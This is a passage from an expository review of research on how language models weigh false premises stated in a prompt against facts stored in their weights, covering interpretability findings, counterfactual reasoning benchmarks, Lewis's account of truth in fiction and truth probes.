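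The wall context reduced the N400 to "hang" from −1.67 to −0.88 microvolts and increased the N400 to "pour" from −0.64 to −1.15. Werning and Cosentino had measured how related the verbs were to the contexts with latent semantic analysis, which, like word vectors, is based on which words occur together. They found no significant difference, so relatedness as they measured it can't explain why the two N400s changed in opposite directions. Readers seem to have worked out what a funnel on a wall could be used for. After the wall context, "hang" was not significantly easier than "pour" (p = .34), so the context reduced the advantage of "pour" but did not significantly reverse it.

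That is good evidence against an explanation based only on averaged word vectors, although Werning and Cosentino measured relatedness on English translations of the Italian stories. It is much weaker evidence against an explanation based on language models, which use word order and might well learn that people hang coats on things that stick out of walls.

Surprisal can be more sensitive than the N400 to whether a word is plausible in context. In a conference paper that preceded their 2025 article, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) found that surprisal predicted a larger N400 for implausible words that were associated with the context, in a case where readers had shown no increase. A model's surprisal therefore doesn't reliably show how much people rely on association, even when surprisal and the N400 show the same pattern for the peanut story.

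### A test that could separate them in a model

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, ran a similar test on language models, using Ferguson and Sanford's texts about vegetarian cats as the basis for more than 10,000 similar items. They compared the probabilities that models gave to "fish" and "cabbages" as food for the cats. In the crucial condition, the text mentions vegetarian cats and then returns to the real world: "In reality, families feed cats with". A model that relies on word associations with "vegetarians" will still give the higher probability to "cabbages", while one that uses the meaning of the whole text will switch to "fish".

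| Model | Prefers "cabbages" after "Because cats are carnivores" | After "If cats were vegetarians" | After "If cats were vegetarians … In reality" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 29.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 14.3% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| RoBERTa | 26.5% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| MPNet | 15.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2.5% | 71.3% | 28.0% |

All five models would pass a test that used only the first two conditions, but the third condition shows that four of them were mostly reacting to the word "vegetarians". GPT-3, by far the largest, did much better, but not consistently. On the smaller set of items from the original experiments, its preference for the counterfactual word fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

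"In reality" also makes the test easier, because a model could learn to ignore everything before that phrase and rely on ordinary facts about cats. Li and colleagues removed this shortcut by writing about "pets", whose diet nobody knows in advance. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they aren't, while "Because the pets are vegetarians" means that they are. In the large set of items, GPT-3 chose "fish" 47.6% of the time after "if" and 32.2% after "because". The wording made a difference, but GPT-3 still chose "cabbages" more often than not after "if", where "fish" is the right answer.

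The peanut story could be written in two versions that differ only in who feels what. In one, a peanut is crazy about an almond, who finds him boring. In the other, the almond is crazy about the peanut, who finds her boring. If the pronouns are matched, both versions contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical and equally distant from "in love". A model that tracks the characters should assign "The peanut was in love" a higher probability after the first version than after the second, and "The almond was in love" a lower one. Half of the stories should mention the characters in the opposite order, so that a model can't succeed by linking the feeling to the nearest name.

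A harder test would be whether models can infer consequences that the stories leave unstated. If both stories ended with the almond moving to another jar, the peanut should be sad in the first and relieved in the second, although neither text says so and the words before the ending are the same. Human readers would have to take the same test, with their N400 and P600 recorded, before anyone could say that models and people do the same thing.

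A model that passed would be combining the story's words into a representation of who feels what and what follows from it. We couldn't tell from surprisal what form that representation takes or where in the model it is stored.

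## How does a premise in the prompt beat a fact stored in the weights?

GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple". If the prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model has two candidate answers, one from its training and one from the prompt. Ortu, Jin and colleagues tested it on 10,000 such prompts in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024). It ranked the answer from the prompt above the one from training in 96% of them.

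These prompts are much simpler than the peanut story. Each answer is a single token, so researchers can follow the score for each answer through the network and see which components raise or lower it.

### Adding up the contributions

Before a transformer produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit for "Google" is the product of the residual stream vector at the last position, x, and a fixed vector for that word:

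logit(Google) = u(Google) · x

The gap between two logits determines how much more probable one word is than the other:

P(Google) ÷ P(Apple) = e^(logit(Google) − logit(Apple))

Since x is a running sum of what the attention heads and feed-forward layers have added, researchers can split the gap into one contribution per component:

Δ(component) = (u(Google) − u(Apple)) · output of the component at the last position

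A positive Δ favours "Google" and a negative one favours "Apple". This method is known as logit attribution. (The formula omits a rescaling step that the model applies to x just before computing the logits.) Here is an example with invented figures:

| Component | Adds to "Google" | Adds to "Apple" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy from the prompt | +4.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Heads that suppress copying | −1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |
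| Feed-forward layers | +5.0 | +4.2 | +0.8 |
| Everything else | +6.0 | +6.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | 13.9 | 11.4 | +2.5 |

A gap of 2.5 makes "Google" about 12 times as probable as "Apple".

In the real model, attention contributes more to the gap than the feed-forward layers do. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) and found that the attention heads of a single layer together contributed up to about 1.3, while no feed-forward layer contributed more than about 0.7. The first five of the model's twelve layers contributed almost nothing.

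### Where each answer enters

Researchers can also use the logit lens, as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues did, to compute logits at any word and layer by treating that layer as the last. Ortu and colleagues found that in the early layers the stated answer appeared mainly at the word "Google". The stored answer was strongest at the subject, "iPhone", where the first feed-forward layer roughly doubled its logit, from 0.9 to 1.93 on average in the second sentence. Later layers bring both answers to the last position, where both logits climb to around 15. The stated answer has the higher logit there from about the fifth layer.

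The part of this account about the stated answer has held up better than the part about the stored one. In Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, Dotsinski and colleagues found the true answer mainly at the words expressing the relation, such as "was developed by", and not at the subject. They also noticed that many subjects were products whose names contain the right answer, such as the "Honda Aviator". Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* that the subject's name contains the right answer in 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 29% of those for Pythia. In those prompts the model doesn't need to recall either answer, because both are in the text.

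The prompts were supposed to include only facts the model knew, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2's top prediction without the premise was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After they rebuilt the set, the model still gave the true answer to only 5% of the prompts with a false premise, so the main result doesn't depend on this mistake.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains more fully how a stored fact reaches the last position, using prompts such as "plays the sport of" after an athlete's name. Some attention heads bring in information about the athlete, others raise the logits of many sports at once, and some do both. The right sport gets the highest logit because these contributions add up. The model therefore assembles a stored answer from several contributions, whereas a head can copy an answer stated in the prompt from one place.

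### The heads that decide

An attention head gathers information from earlier tokens, and it "attends" to the ones it gives the most weight. Ortu and colleagues found that a few of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads mattered much more than the rest. Four heads in the tenth and eleventh layers strongly favoured the stated answer. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10 (named by layer and position, counting from zero), accounted for 70% of the contributions against it.

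Those two heads attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, and lower its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and retrieving "Apple". When the model gives the true answer, it is largely because these heads suppress the false one.

Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4% to under 1%. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the weight each head gives to the false answer by five, and the share of true answers rose to 50%. In the invented example above, this change would make the suppressing heads contribute −5.5 instead of −1.1, so the total would fall from +2.5 to −1.9. "Apple" would become about seven times as probable as "Google", although the logit for "Apple" wouldn't change. In Pythia 6.9B, strengthening three heads raised the share of true answers from 30% to 50%.

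The effect is specific to these heads. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by similar amounts, the model mostly kept giving the false answer.

### Do these heads check facts?

L10H7, one of the two heads that Ortu and colleagues describe as supporting a factual mechanism, was already known to suppress copying in general, not only the copying of falsehoods. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had studied the head on ordinary web text. If the text so far is "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has just occurred. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the model's output.

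The two explanations make different predictions about a prompt whose first sentence is true, such as "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make the model repeat the true answer less often if they suppress copying in general, but not if they suppress only falsehoods. When Campregher and colleagues raised the heads to ten times their normal strength, GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. Pythia's share also fell below 70%, and when it failed it mostly wrote "the" or "also".

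They also separated the prompts whose subject contains the answer from those whose subject doesn't. At the same tenfold strength, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of the first group but only 23% of the second. In the second group, 45% of its answers were neither the true answer nor the one stated in the prompt. So strengthening the heads weakens the leading candidate rather than retrieving the fact, and GPT-2 gives the true answer only if something else already supports it.

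Copy suppression can also lead researchers to underestimate a head's importance when they test it by removing it. If they remove a head that copies, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so the output may change less than expected. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to copy suppression in one narrow task.

### How much depends on repetition

The second sentence of the standard prompt repeats the first verbatim, which encourages copying. Campregher and colleagues varied the wording but kept the claim the same. The table shows how many times GPT-2 gave the true answer across 10,000 prompts, with the two suppressing heads at normal strength and at five times that strength.

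| First sentence | Second sentence | Normal | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone was developed by Google. | iPhone was developed by | 412 | 5,032 |
| Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. | iPhone was developed by | 2,186 | 7,651 |
| Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. | Consider iPhone. It was developed by | 45 | 2,896 |
| Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google. | Many people know iPhone. It was developed by | 10 | 2,990 |

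Every version of the prompt contains the claim that Google developed the iPhone. GPT-2 gave the true answer about 50 times as often when the second sentence dropped the phrase "Consider iPhone" as when it repeated it. If GPT-2 were using the claim as a premise, this change in wording should have made little difference.

Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", and GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time without any change to its heads. The comparison is approximate because they had to use a somewhat different set of prompts. Strengthening the two heads as well seemed to raise the figure to 94%, but that excludes more than 1,300 prompts to which the model now gave neither the true answer nor the one in the premise. It answered 64% of all 4,329 prompts correctly.

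The opening word made much less difference. With "Redefine:" 5.0% of the answers were true, compared with 3.4% with "Fact Check:", even though a reader would take "Fact Check:" as a warning. GPT-2 seems to be continuing a pattern in the text, largely regardless of the instruction about the claim.

### Memory heads and capital cities

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) examined the same conflict a year before Ortu and colleagues, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Yu and colleagues paired every country with every other country's capital, which produced nearly 63,000 prompts. The models were more likely to give the stored answer when the country was common in their training data, and larger models gave it more often overall.

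Pythia-1.4b has a "memory head" that favoured the capital city stored in the weights over the one given in the prompt. Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share that followed memory from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head had much less effect, raising the share of answers from memory only to 50%.

Yu and colleagues found that the head's weights mainly promoted words about geography, which is evidence against their idea that it might represent something like truthfulness. When they applied the same changes to facts on other subjects, the effect disappeared and the model gave more answers that were neither true nor stated in the prompt. Campregher and colleagues later found a similar dependence on subject in Pythia 6.9B, where one head favours the stated answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when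 it is a language.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models from four families. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. The country's frequency affected the results in 17 of the models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. In all four families, the logit lens showed the two answers separating clearly only in the second half of the network.

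They also found that the wording of the question could matter more than the choice of model. After the same false premise, Qwen3-14B gave the stored capital in 0% of cases when the prompt used the question-and-answer format and in 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". So how much a model relies on its prompt or its memory can depend on the wording.

### What survives in newer models?

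The reproductions are consistent with the broad account that attention moves the answer stated in the prompt to the last position, mostly in the later layers, and that other heads can suppress it there. They don't support the idea that some heads specifically promote facts, and it is doubtful that the true answer generally enters at the subject.

We also don't know how often a few heads determine the outcome. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the stated answer. They tried switching it off and, separately, strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, but these changes only raised the share of true answers from 15% to 22%. More heads may be involved in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell which, and they note that the lens may be unreliable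 in larger models.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, used other methods on three newer models with three or four billion weights, and found heads that clearly affect which answer the model gives. They ranked the heads by how much a small change in each one's output would shift the gap between the two answers. They then replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favoured the prompt with their average values. The share of answers that followed the false claim fell by 31 percentage points in Llama 3.2, 41 in Qwen 2.5 and 83 in Gemma 3. Replacing five random heads from the later layers made almost no difference on average. Replacing the top five memory heads changed the share by at most 25 points, which fits the idea that stored facts come from more parts of the model than facts stated in the prompt.

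These results don't contradict the finding for Llama 3.1 8B, because Pandere and colleagues changed five heads at once, chose them differently and tested smaller models. It seems likely that newer models still have heads that specialise in using the prompt, but that researchers can't count on finding one or two that determine whether a model answers from the prompt or from its weights.

Pandere and colleagues mainly studied instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. They compared each base model with its tuned version and gave the false claim either in one sentence or in a longer passage with supposed evidence. The table shows how often the models followed the claim.

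| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false statement, but they still relied mostly on the same heads. Eight or nine of the ten most important heads in each base model were also among the top ten in its tuned version. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how strongly existing heads act and doesn't build a new circuit.

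They attribute the longer passages' success to their coherence and apparent evidence. But each passage also repeats the false answer three to five times, and repetition alone can be enough. When Fouilhé and colleagues simply stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model they tested preferred it in at least 85% of cases. A fair test of the evidence would compare each passage with the bare claim repeated equally often.

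Fouilhé and colleagues found that tuning made the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 rely more on memory, by 21 points on average, but made Qwen3 models rely on it 13 points less. We therefore can't yet say that tuning generally makes models rely more on memory.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked for one general circuit that resolves conflicts between incompatible facts a model has learned, and found that such a circuit was unlikely to exist. The outcome seemed to depend on which fact the prompt activated more strongly. The model had learned both facts, so the result may not apply when a prompt contradicts a learned fact.

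### A direction that controls the choice

Even if no single head determines whether the model uses the prompt or the stored fact, the choice might still depend on something simple in the residual stream that many components affect. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained the model to reliably follow an instruction either to ignore the context or to answer only from it, when the context was a false statement such as "The capital of France is London".

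They then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction. Copying the attention output of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the answer from the prompt didn't become probable until after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select which source to use before it computes the answer.

In the residual stream after layer 16 they searched for a single direction, u, that carries this choice. They trained u so that transferring only the part of the vector along u, with everything else left alone, would switch the answer. They could then remove the instruction and set that part by hand:

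new vector = old vector − (u · old vector) u + c u

where u has length 1. Setting c to 6 makes the model follow the prompt, and setting it to −6 makes it follow memory. They counted the model as correct on a prompt only if it gave the right answer under both settings. It did so for 83% of prompts, compared with 95% when it had written instructions instead. The same direction worked for 73% of prompts in the ordinary tuned version of Llama, which had never been trained on the task. In the base model it failed completely unless the prompt included worked examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

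These results are strong evidence that one direction, u, can control whether a model follows the prompt or the stored fact, including in models that nobody had trained for it. They are weaker evidence about ordinary prompts with no instruction, and they don't show that the value along u explains why a model follows one false premise and rejects another in those prompts.

Making a model answer from memory takes a stronger push than making it copy from the prompt. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) averaged a model's activations over sentences that make a false claim about a subject, and separately over sentences that mention the false answer in an irrelevant remark. Adding the difference between the two averages pushes the model towards memory, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the prompt. To restore memory, they had to multiply the difference by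 30 and add it at the false answer, which also made the model's text less fluent. To induce copying, they had to multiply it by only 3, and could subtract it at several places in the prompt.

A smaller push didn't mean a higher success rate. In Gemma 2 2B, on one set of questions, the best setting restored the true answer in 66% of cases and induced copying in 34%. The copying is still odd, because the text in those cases made no claim about the subject and only mentioned a name, in sentences of the form "Official logs include the Dublin entry". The push led the model to give that name as the answer anyway.

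### Repeating a claim without accepting it

Even without any steering, models also favour words from the prompt. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that they assign a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, although meaning influences the size of the effect. Models may therefore choose "Google" partly because it appears in the prompt.

Negating the premise can show how much of the effect comes from the word simply appearing in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues changed "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London" and again asked for the capital. The change made little difference to how often the smallest Pythia model (160 million weights) preferred "London", but it lowered that figure by 42 points in the largest (12 billion). The small model is mostly reacting to the word, while the large one also makes some use of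 what the sentence says about it.

Even a model that handles negation may only be copying the right word from the prompt. Minder and colleagues also tested models on arithmetic problems in which the prompt redefines a result. The models did better when the prompt stated the final answer, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when it changed only a step, as in "5+1 = 8", and they had to work out that (5+1)/2 is now 4.

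The peanut story differs from all of these prompts because "in love" hasn't appeared when the model has to predict it. Copying heads can't explain why the phrase becomes probable, so the circuits found with capitals and companies may not explain much about how a model follows that story. A model that answers "Google" also doesn't necessarily treat the premise as true. If Google had developed the iPhone, the phone's developer would be headquartered in Mountain View instead of Cupertino, but a head that copies from the prompt can't supply "Mountain View" because the prompt doesn't mention it.

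## Can a model reason from a false premise without losing what it knows?

If Paris were in Italy, which language would its street signs use? Most people would answer "Italian", a word that doesn't appear in the question. They set aside the fact that Paris is in France, accept for now that it is in Italy, and add something they already know about Italy:

Paris → Italy (from the premise)  
Italy → Italian (from memory)

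A model that ignored the premise would answer "French". One that only copied from the prompt, as some attention heads do, might answer "Italy". To answer correctly, a model needs selective override: it must replace the stored facts that the premise changes and keep all the others. Under the same premise, for example, it should still answer that Berlin's signs are in German.

Developers face the same problem when they change a fact in a model's weights instead of in its prompt. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that if they edit which team an athlete plays for, facts that depend on the team should also change, but the athlete's nationality should stay the same.

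### Ignoring the premise and overusing it

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested selective override with yes-or-no questions about causes. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that one event causes another. They tested GPT-4o with and without instructions to reason step by step, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 160 counterfactual examples, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

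| What the premise does | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75%, or about 90% with fine-tuning |
| Contradicts a known fact | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | near 50%, slightly higher with fine-tuning |
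| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain cause flooding? | high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models don't consistently follow either the stored fact or the stated one when the two conflict. The questions may partly explain this result. It isn't obvious that cacti grow better because a desert has expanded, and the prompt asked whether one event "logically" causes the other, which encourages a cautious "no".

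They also suspect that developers' later training, which rewards models for agreeing with known facts, makes models keep relying on those facts. To remove that influence, they trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world, a knowledge graph of entities joined by relations. The models memorised single facts, such as that A leads to B and B leads to C, and trained until they could also answer two-step questions that were not in their training data, such as what A leads to in two steps.

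The researchers then fine-tuned these models on two-step questions with a premise that changed one fact. There were equal numbers of three kinds, which they illustrate with real places:

- In "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?", the premise changes the first step and memory supplies the second. The question about street signs is of this kind.
- In "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", memory supplies the first step and the premise changes the second. The premise already contains the answer.
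- If New York were in Canada, the Eiffel Tower would still be in France, so the premise is irrelevant.

The models first learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, which is always right for questions like the one about the Eiffel Tower in Italy. They could learn to combine a premise with stored facts, but they never learned to tell when the premise was relevant. Throughout training, they did badly on questions with an irrelevant premise. Yamin and colleagues call this failure context-overfitting. Its opposite, context-ignoring, was the main problem in GPT-4o and GPT-5.

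Yamin and colleagues also conclude that this kind of fine-tuning often degrades stored knowledge. Low accuracy with irrelevant premises isn't enough to show that, because a model could retain every fact and still get these questions wrong by copying from the prompt. To test whether it had lost any facts, the researchers would need to ask the fine-tuned model the same questions without a premise. Fine-tuning also affected real models differently, making Llama 3.1 8B less accurate and GPT-4o more accurate when the premises were irrelevant.

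When Yamin and colleagues mixed counterfactual questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind of question. So a small transformer can learn selective override, at least in a simple world, but it has trouble learning it after that training from a narrow set of examples.

### Changing one quantity and keeping the rest

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, removed language and stored facts from the problem altogether. They trained small networks on pairs of numbers related by

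y = βx + u

where β is the same for every pair in a prompt and u is particular to each pair. After several pairs, the prompt picks out one of them and asks what y would have been if x had been different. Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3, y = 7. Then u must be 7 − 2 × 3 = 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The network has to change x but keep the u of that particular pair, much as a reader changes one fact and keeps the rest of the situation.

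A 12-layer GPT-2-style network learned to do this almost perfectly. Networks with only feed-forward layers learned nothing, because those layers can't pass information between tokens. A network with eight attention heads did better when the heads were spread over more layers, which fits the idea that later heads build on the results of earlier ones. Training on more varied data also helped.

The experiment shows that transformers can work out what a change affects and what it leaves unchanged. But each prompt contained everything specific to its problem, and no stored fact contradicted it. The networks' success therefore doesn't explain how a model could override what it knows and accept that Paris is in Italy.

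### Undoing the premise

Researchers normally need to know the right answer to a counterfactual question before they can mark a model's response. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, avoid this by having the model change a question and then change it back. For example:

1. A baker makes 12 loaves and sells 5. How many are left? (7)
2. Suppose the baker had made 20. How many would be left? (15)
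3. Now suppose the baker had made 12 after all. How many would be left? (7)

The model shows double counterfactual consistency if its first and third answers match, even if both are wrong. A model that answered 8, 15 and 8 would also be consistent.

The measure has a serious gap because it doesn't check the second answer. A model that ignored both changes and answered 7 every time would get a perfect score without using the counterfactual premise. The model also normally writes all three answers in one response, so it can copy the first into the third. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut when they use consistency as a training reward, and suggest running the steps separately where the shortcut matters.

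Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, most models were more often accurate than consistent. The reverse was generally true on CruxEval, which asks about the inputs and outputs of short computer programs. Both scores were low on competition mathematics. Lin and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that models had memorised answers. Another possible explanation is that a three-step task offers more chances to make a mistake. In several of the responses they examined, the model went wrong at the third step because it failed to undo its own change.

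Other evidence suggests that models have trouble fully discarding a statement. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used prompts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn day still influenced the prediction of when the meeting was. The odds of predicting the withdrawn day rather than the correct one were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in a control prompt where Thursday was the day of a dinner. This doesn't mean that the models usually answered "Thursday".

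Lin and colleagues also used consistency to choose between answers, sampling from a model until its first and third answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. The method made most of the models more accurate on versions of GSM8K with an added condition or irrelevant information, but helped little on the original problems. On a counterfactual version of CruxEval, only the Llama models improved.

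### How models of 2026 do

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reason as well about invented facts as about familiar ones. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every text with invented names, dates and numbers, keeping the same reasoning steps.

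Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine models, answered 95.67% of the questions correctly with the real texts and 92.30% with the invented ones. Its accuracy dropped only slightly, but it made 1.78 times as many errors. All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, but when they got these wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar facts therefore seem to help models reason in some way other than by supplying the answer.

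A text about an entirely invented space program doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training. Conflicts arise when only some details are invented, such as the date of a real mission. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the details, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered. So models find a mixture of true and false details harder than a consistently invented world, and most stories contain such a mixture. More reasoning didn't close the gap between real and invented texts in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort, a difference that may be due to chance.

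Models have more trouble when they must work out a long chain of consequences themselves. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six frontier models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11.

Half of each score reflects how many of the causal links in an answer were clearly stated, and the other half reflects how well the answer met criteria written for that question, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as the top scorer, judged the answers. Without scores for answers written by people, it is hard to tell how low 64.62 is.

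In every model, answers that scored below 60 more often had missing or unsupported causal steps than drifted away from the premise. Missing or unsupported steps appeared in 49% to 70% of these answers, depending on the model. Drift appeared in 14.5% of GPT-5.5's, 30.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and 36% to 39% of the other models'.

The near-chance results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 therefore don't establish a limit on what current models can do with a false premise. The 2026 tests differ too much from the earlier one to measure the improvement, and developers have released stronger models since. But the best models in these tests still reasoned somewhat less reliably about unfamiliar facts, and their long explanations often had gaps.

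### What would a correct answer be?

Stories seldom list everything their premises change. Even the question about Paris is less clear than it looks. South Tyrol became part of Italy after the First World War, and street signs there are in both German and Italian. If Paris had become Italian in a similar way, its signs might be in both French and Italian.

David Lewis adapted his account of counterfactuals into a general standard for what is true in a story. In *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis (1978) considers the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if it is true in whichever of these worlds differ least from our own. The literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan calls the corresponding rule for readers the principle of minimal departure. The handbook entry *Possible Worlds* explains that if a story mentions a winged horse, readers imagine an animal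 like a real horse in every respect except its wings.

The principle also covers facts that a story never mentions. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests whether language models can find plot holes, gives the example that Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo in the Sherlock Holmes stories, because nothing in them suggests that London is laid out differently. If a novelist says only that death caps are harmless in one valley, death caps are still deadly in the next, and other deadly mushrooms are still deadly in both.

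Because our own world is sometimes the wrong starting point, Lewis also gave a version that starts from what the community that produced the story believed. For example, some Europeans once thought that swallows spent the winter under water. If a story of theirs leaves out where the swallows go, the birds migrate under the version based on our world, but sleep in a pond under the version based on the community's beliefs.

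Readers also use what they know from other stories. In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis imagines a dragon called Scrulch, who can breathe fire even if his own tale says little about it, because dragons in other tales do. A model that departed from reality as little as possible might infer that Scrulch can't breathe fire.

Some questions have no answer, such as how many children Lady Macbeth had, and a good model should say so. Others have conflicting answers. Watson's single wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. Lewis's preferred solution in 1983 was to accept each claim as true in the stories but not to combine them into the claim that Watson had two wounds. Lin and colleagues' example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" raises a similar problem. The answer should be "no" if we keep the definition of a prime and "yes"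 if we keep ordinary arithmetic, so a model's answer is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

Researchers can also fault a model for following the principle. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked four models, including GPT-4 Turbo, for stories in which a given statement was true. When the statement was about unicorns, nobody in the stories believed in them until someone found one deep in the jungle. Khatun and Brown took this as a sign that the models lacked a stable picture of the world, because none of the stories began in a world where unicorns were ordinary. But a world with one hidden unicorn differs less from ours than a world full of them, so by Lewis's standard the models chose the more natural setting.

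## Does an imagined setting change what a model represents as true?

When a model reasons correctly from a story's premise that death caps are harmless, its activations might still represent the premise as false, much as a novelist writing that story would still know the mushrooms are deadly. Or they might represent the premise as true for as long as the story lasts. The model could give the same answers in both cases, so researchers have used truth probes to look for the difference.

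Two studies appear to disagree. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's representation of which answers are factual can reverse within a few exchanges. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports that models playing historical figures made false claims fluently, but their internal representation of those claims hardly changed.

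### Facts that flip during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights. They used yes-or-no questions for which "yes" was right as often as "no", so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the word "yes". Some were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

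They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream as it processed the answer. This let them examine answers the model would never have given itself. They then trained a probe on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the other 10% for testing. To summarise how well the probe separated the answers to a set of questions, they calculated

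margin = sum over questions of [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score, higher for answers it classes as factual. Suppose, with invented figures, that "No" scores +3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound in space. That question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and +2, it adds −3. A negative total means that the probe mostly ranks wrong answers above right ones.

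The first test was a simple game in which a user tells the model that today is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow. In one, the answer is that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After these three exchanges, the probe's margin on new science questions was negative. A similar probe for ethical questions also reversed. Qwen3 14B, a model from another company, showed the same pattern.

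Three exchanges are unlikely to have erased Gemma's knowledge of science. The probe had more likely learned to detect the expected answer, which is normally the true one because developers train models to answer truthfully. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on questions asked both with no earlier conversation and on opposite day, so that it could succeed only by detecting something that tracked the facts even when the expected answers reversed. They used the new probe for their main experiments.

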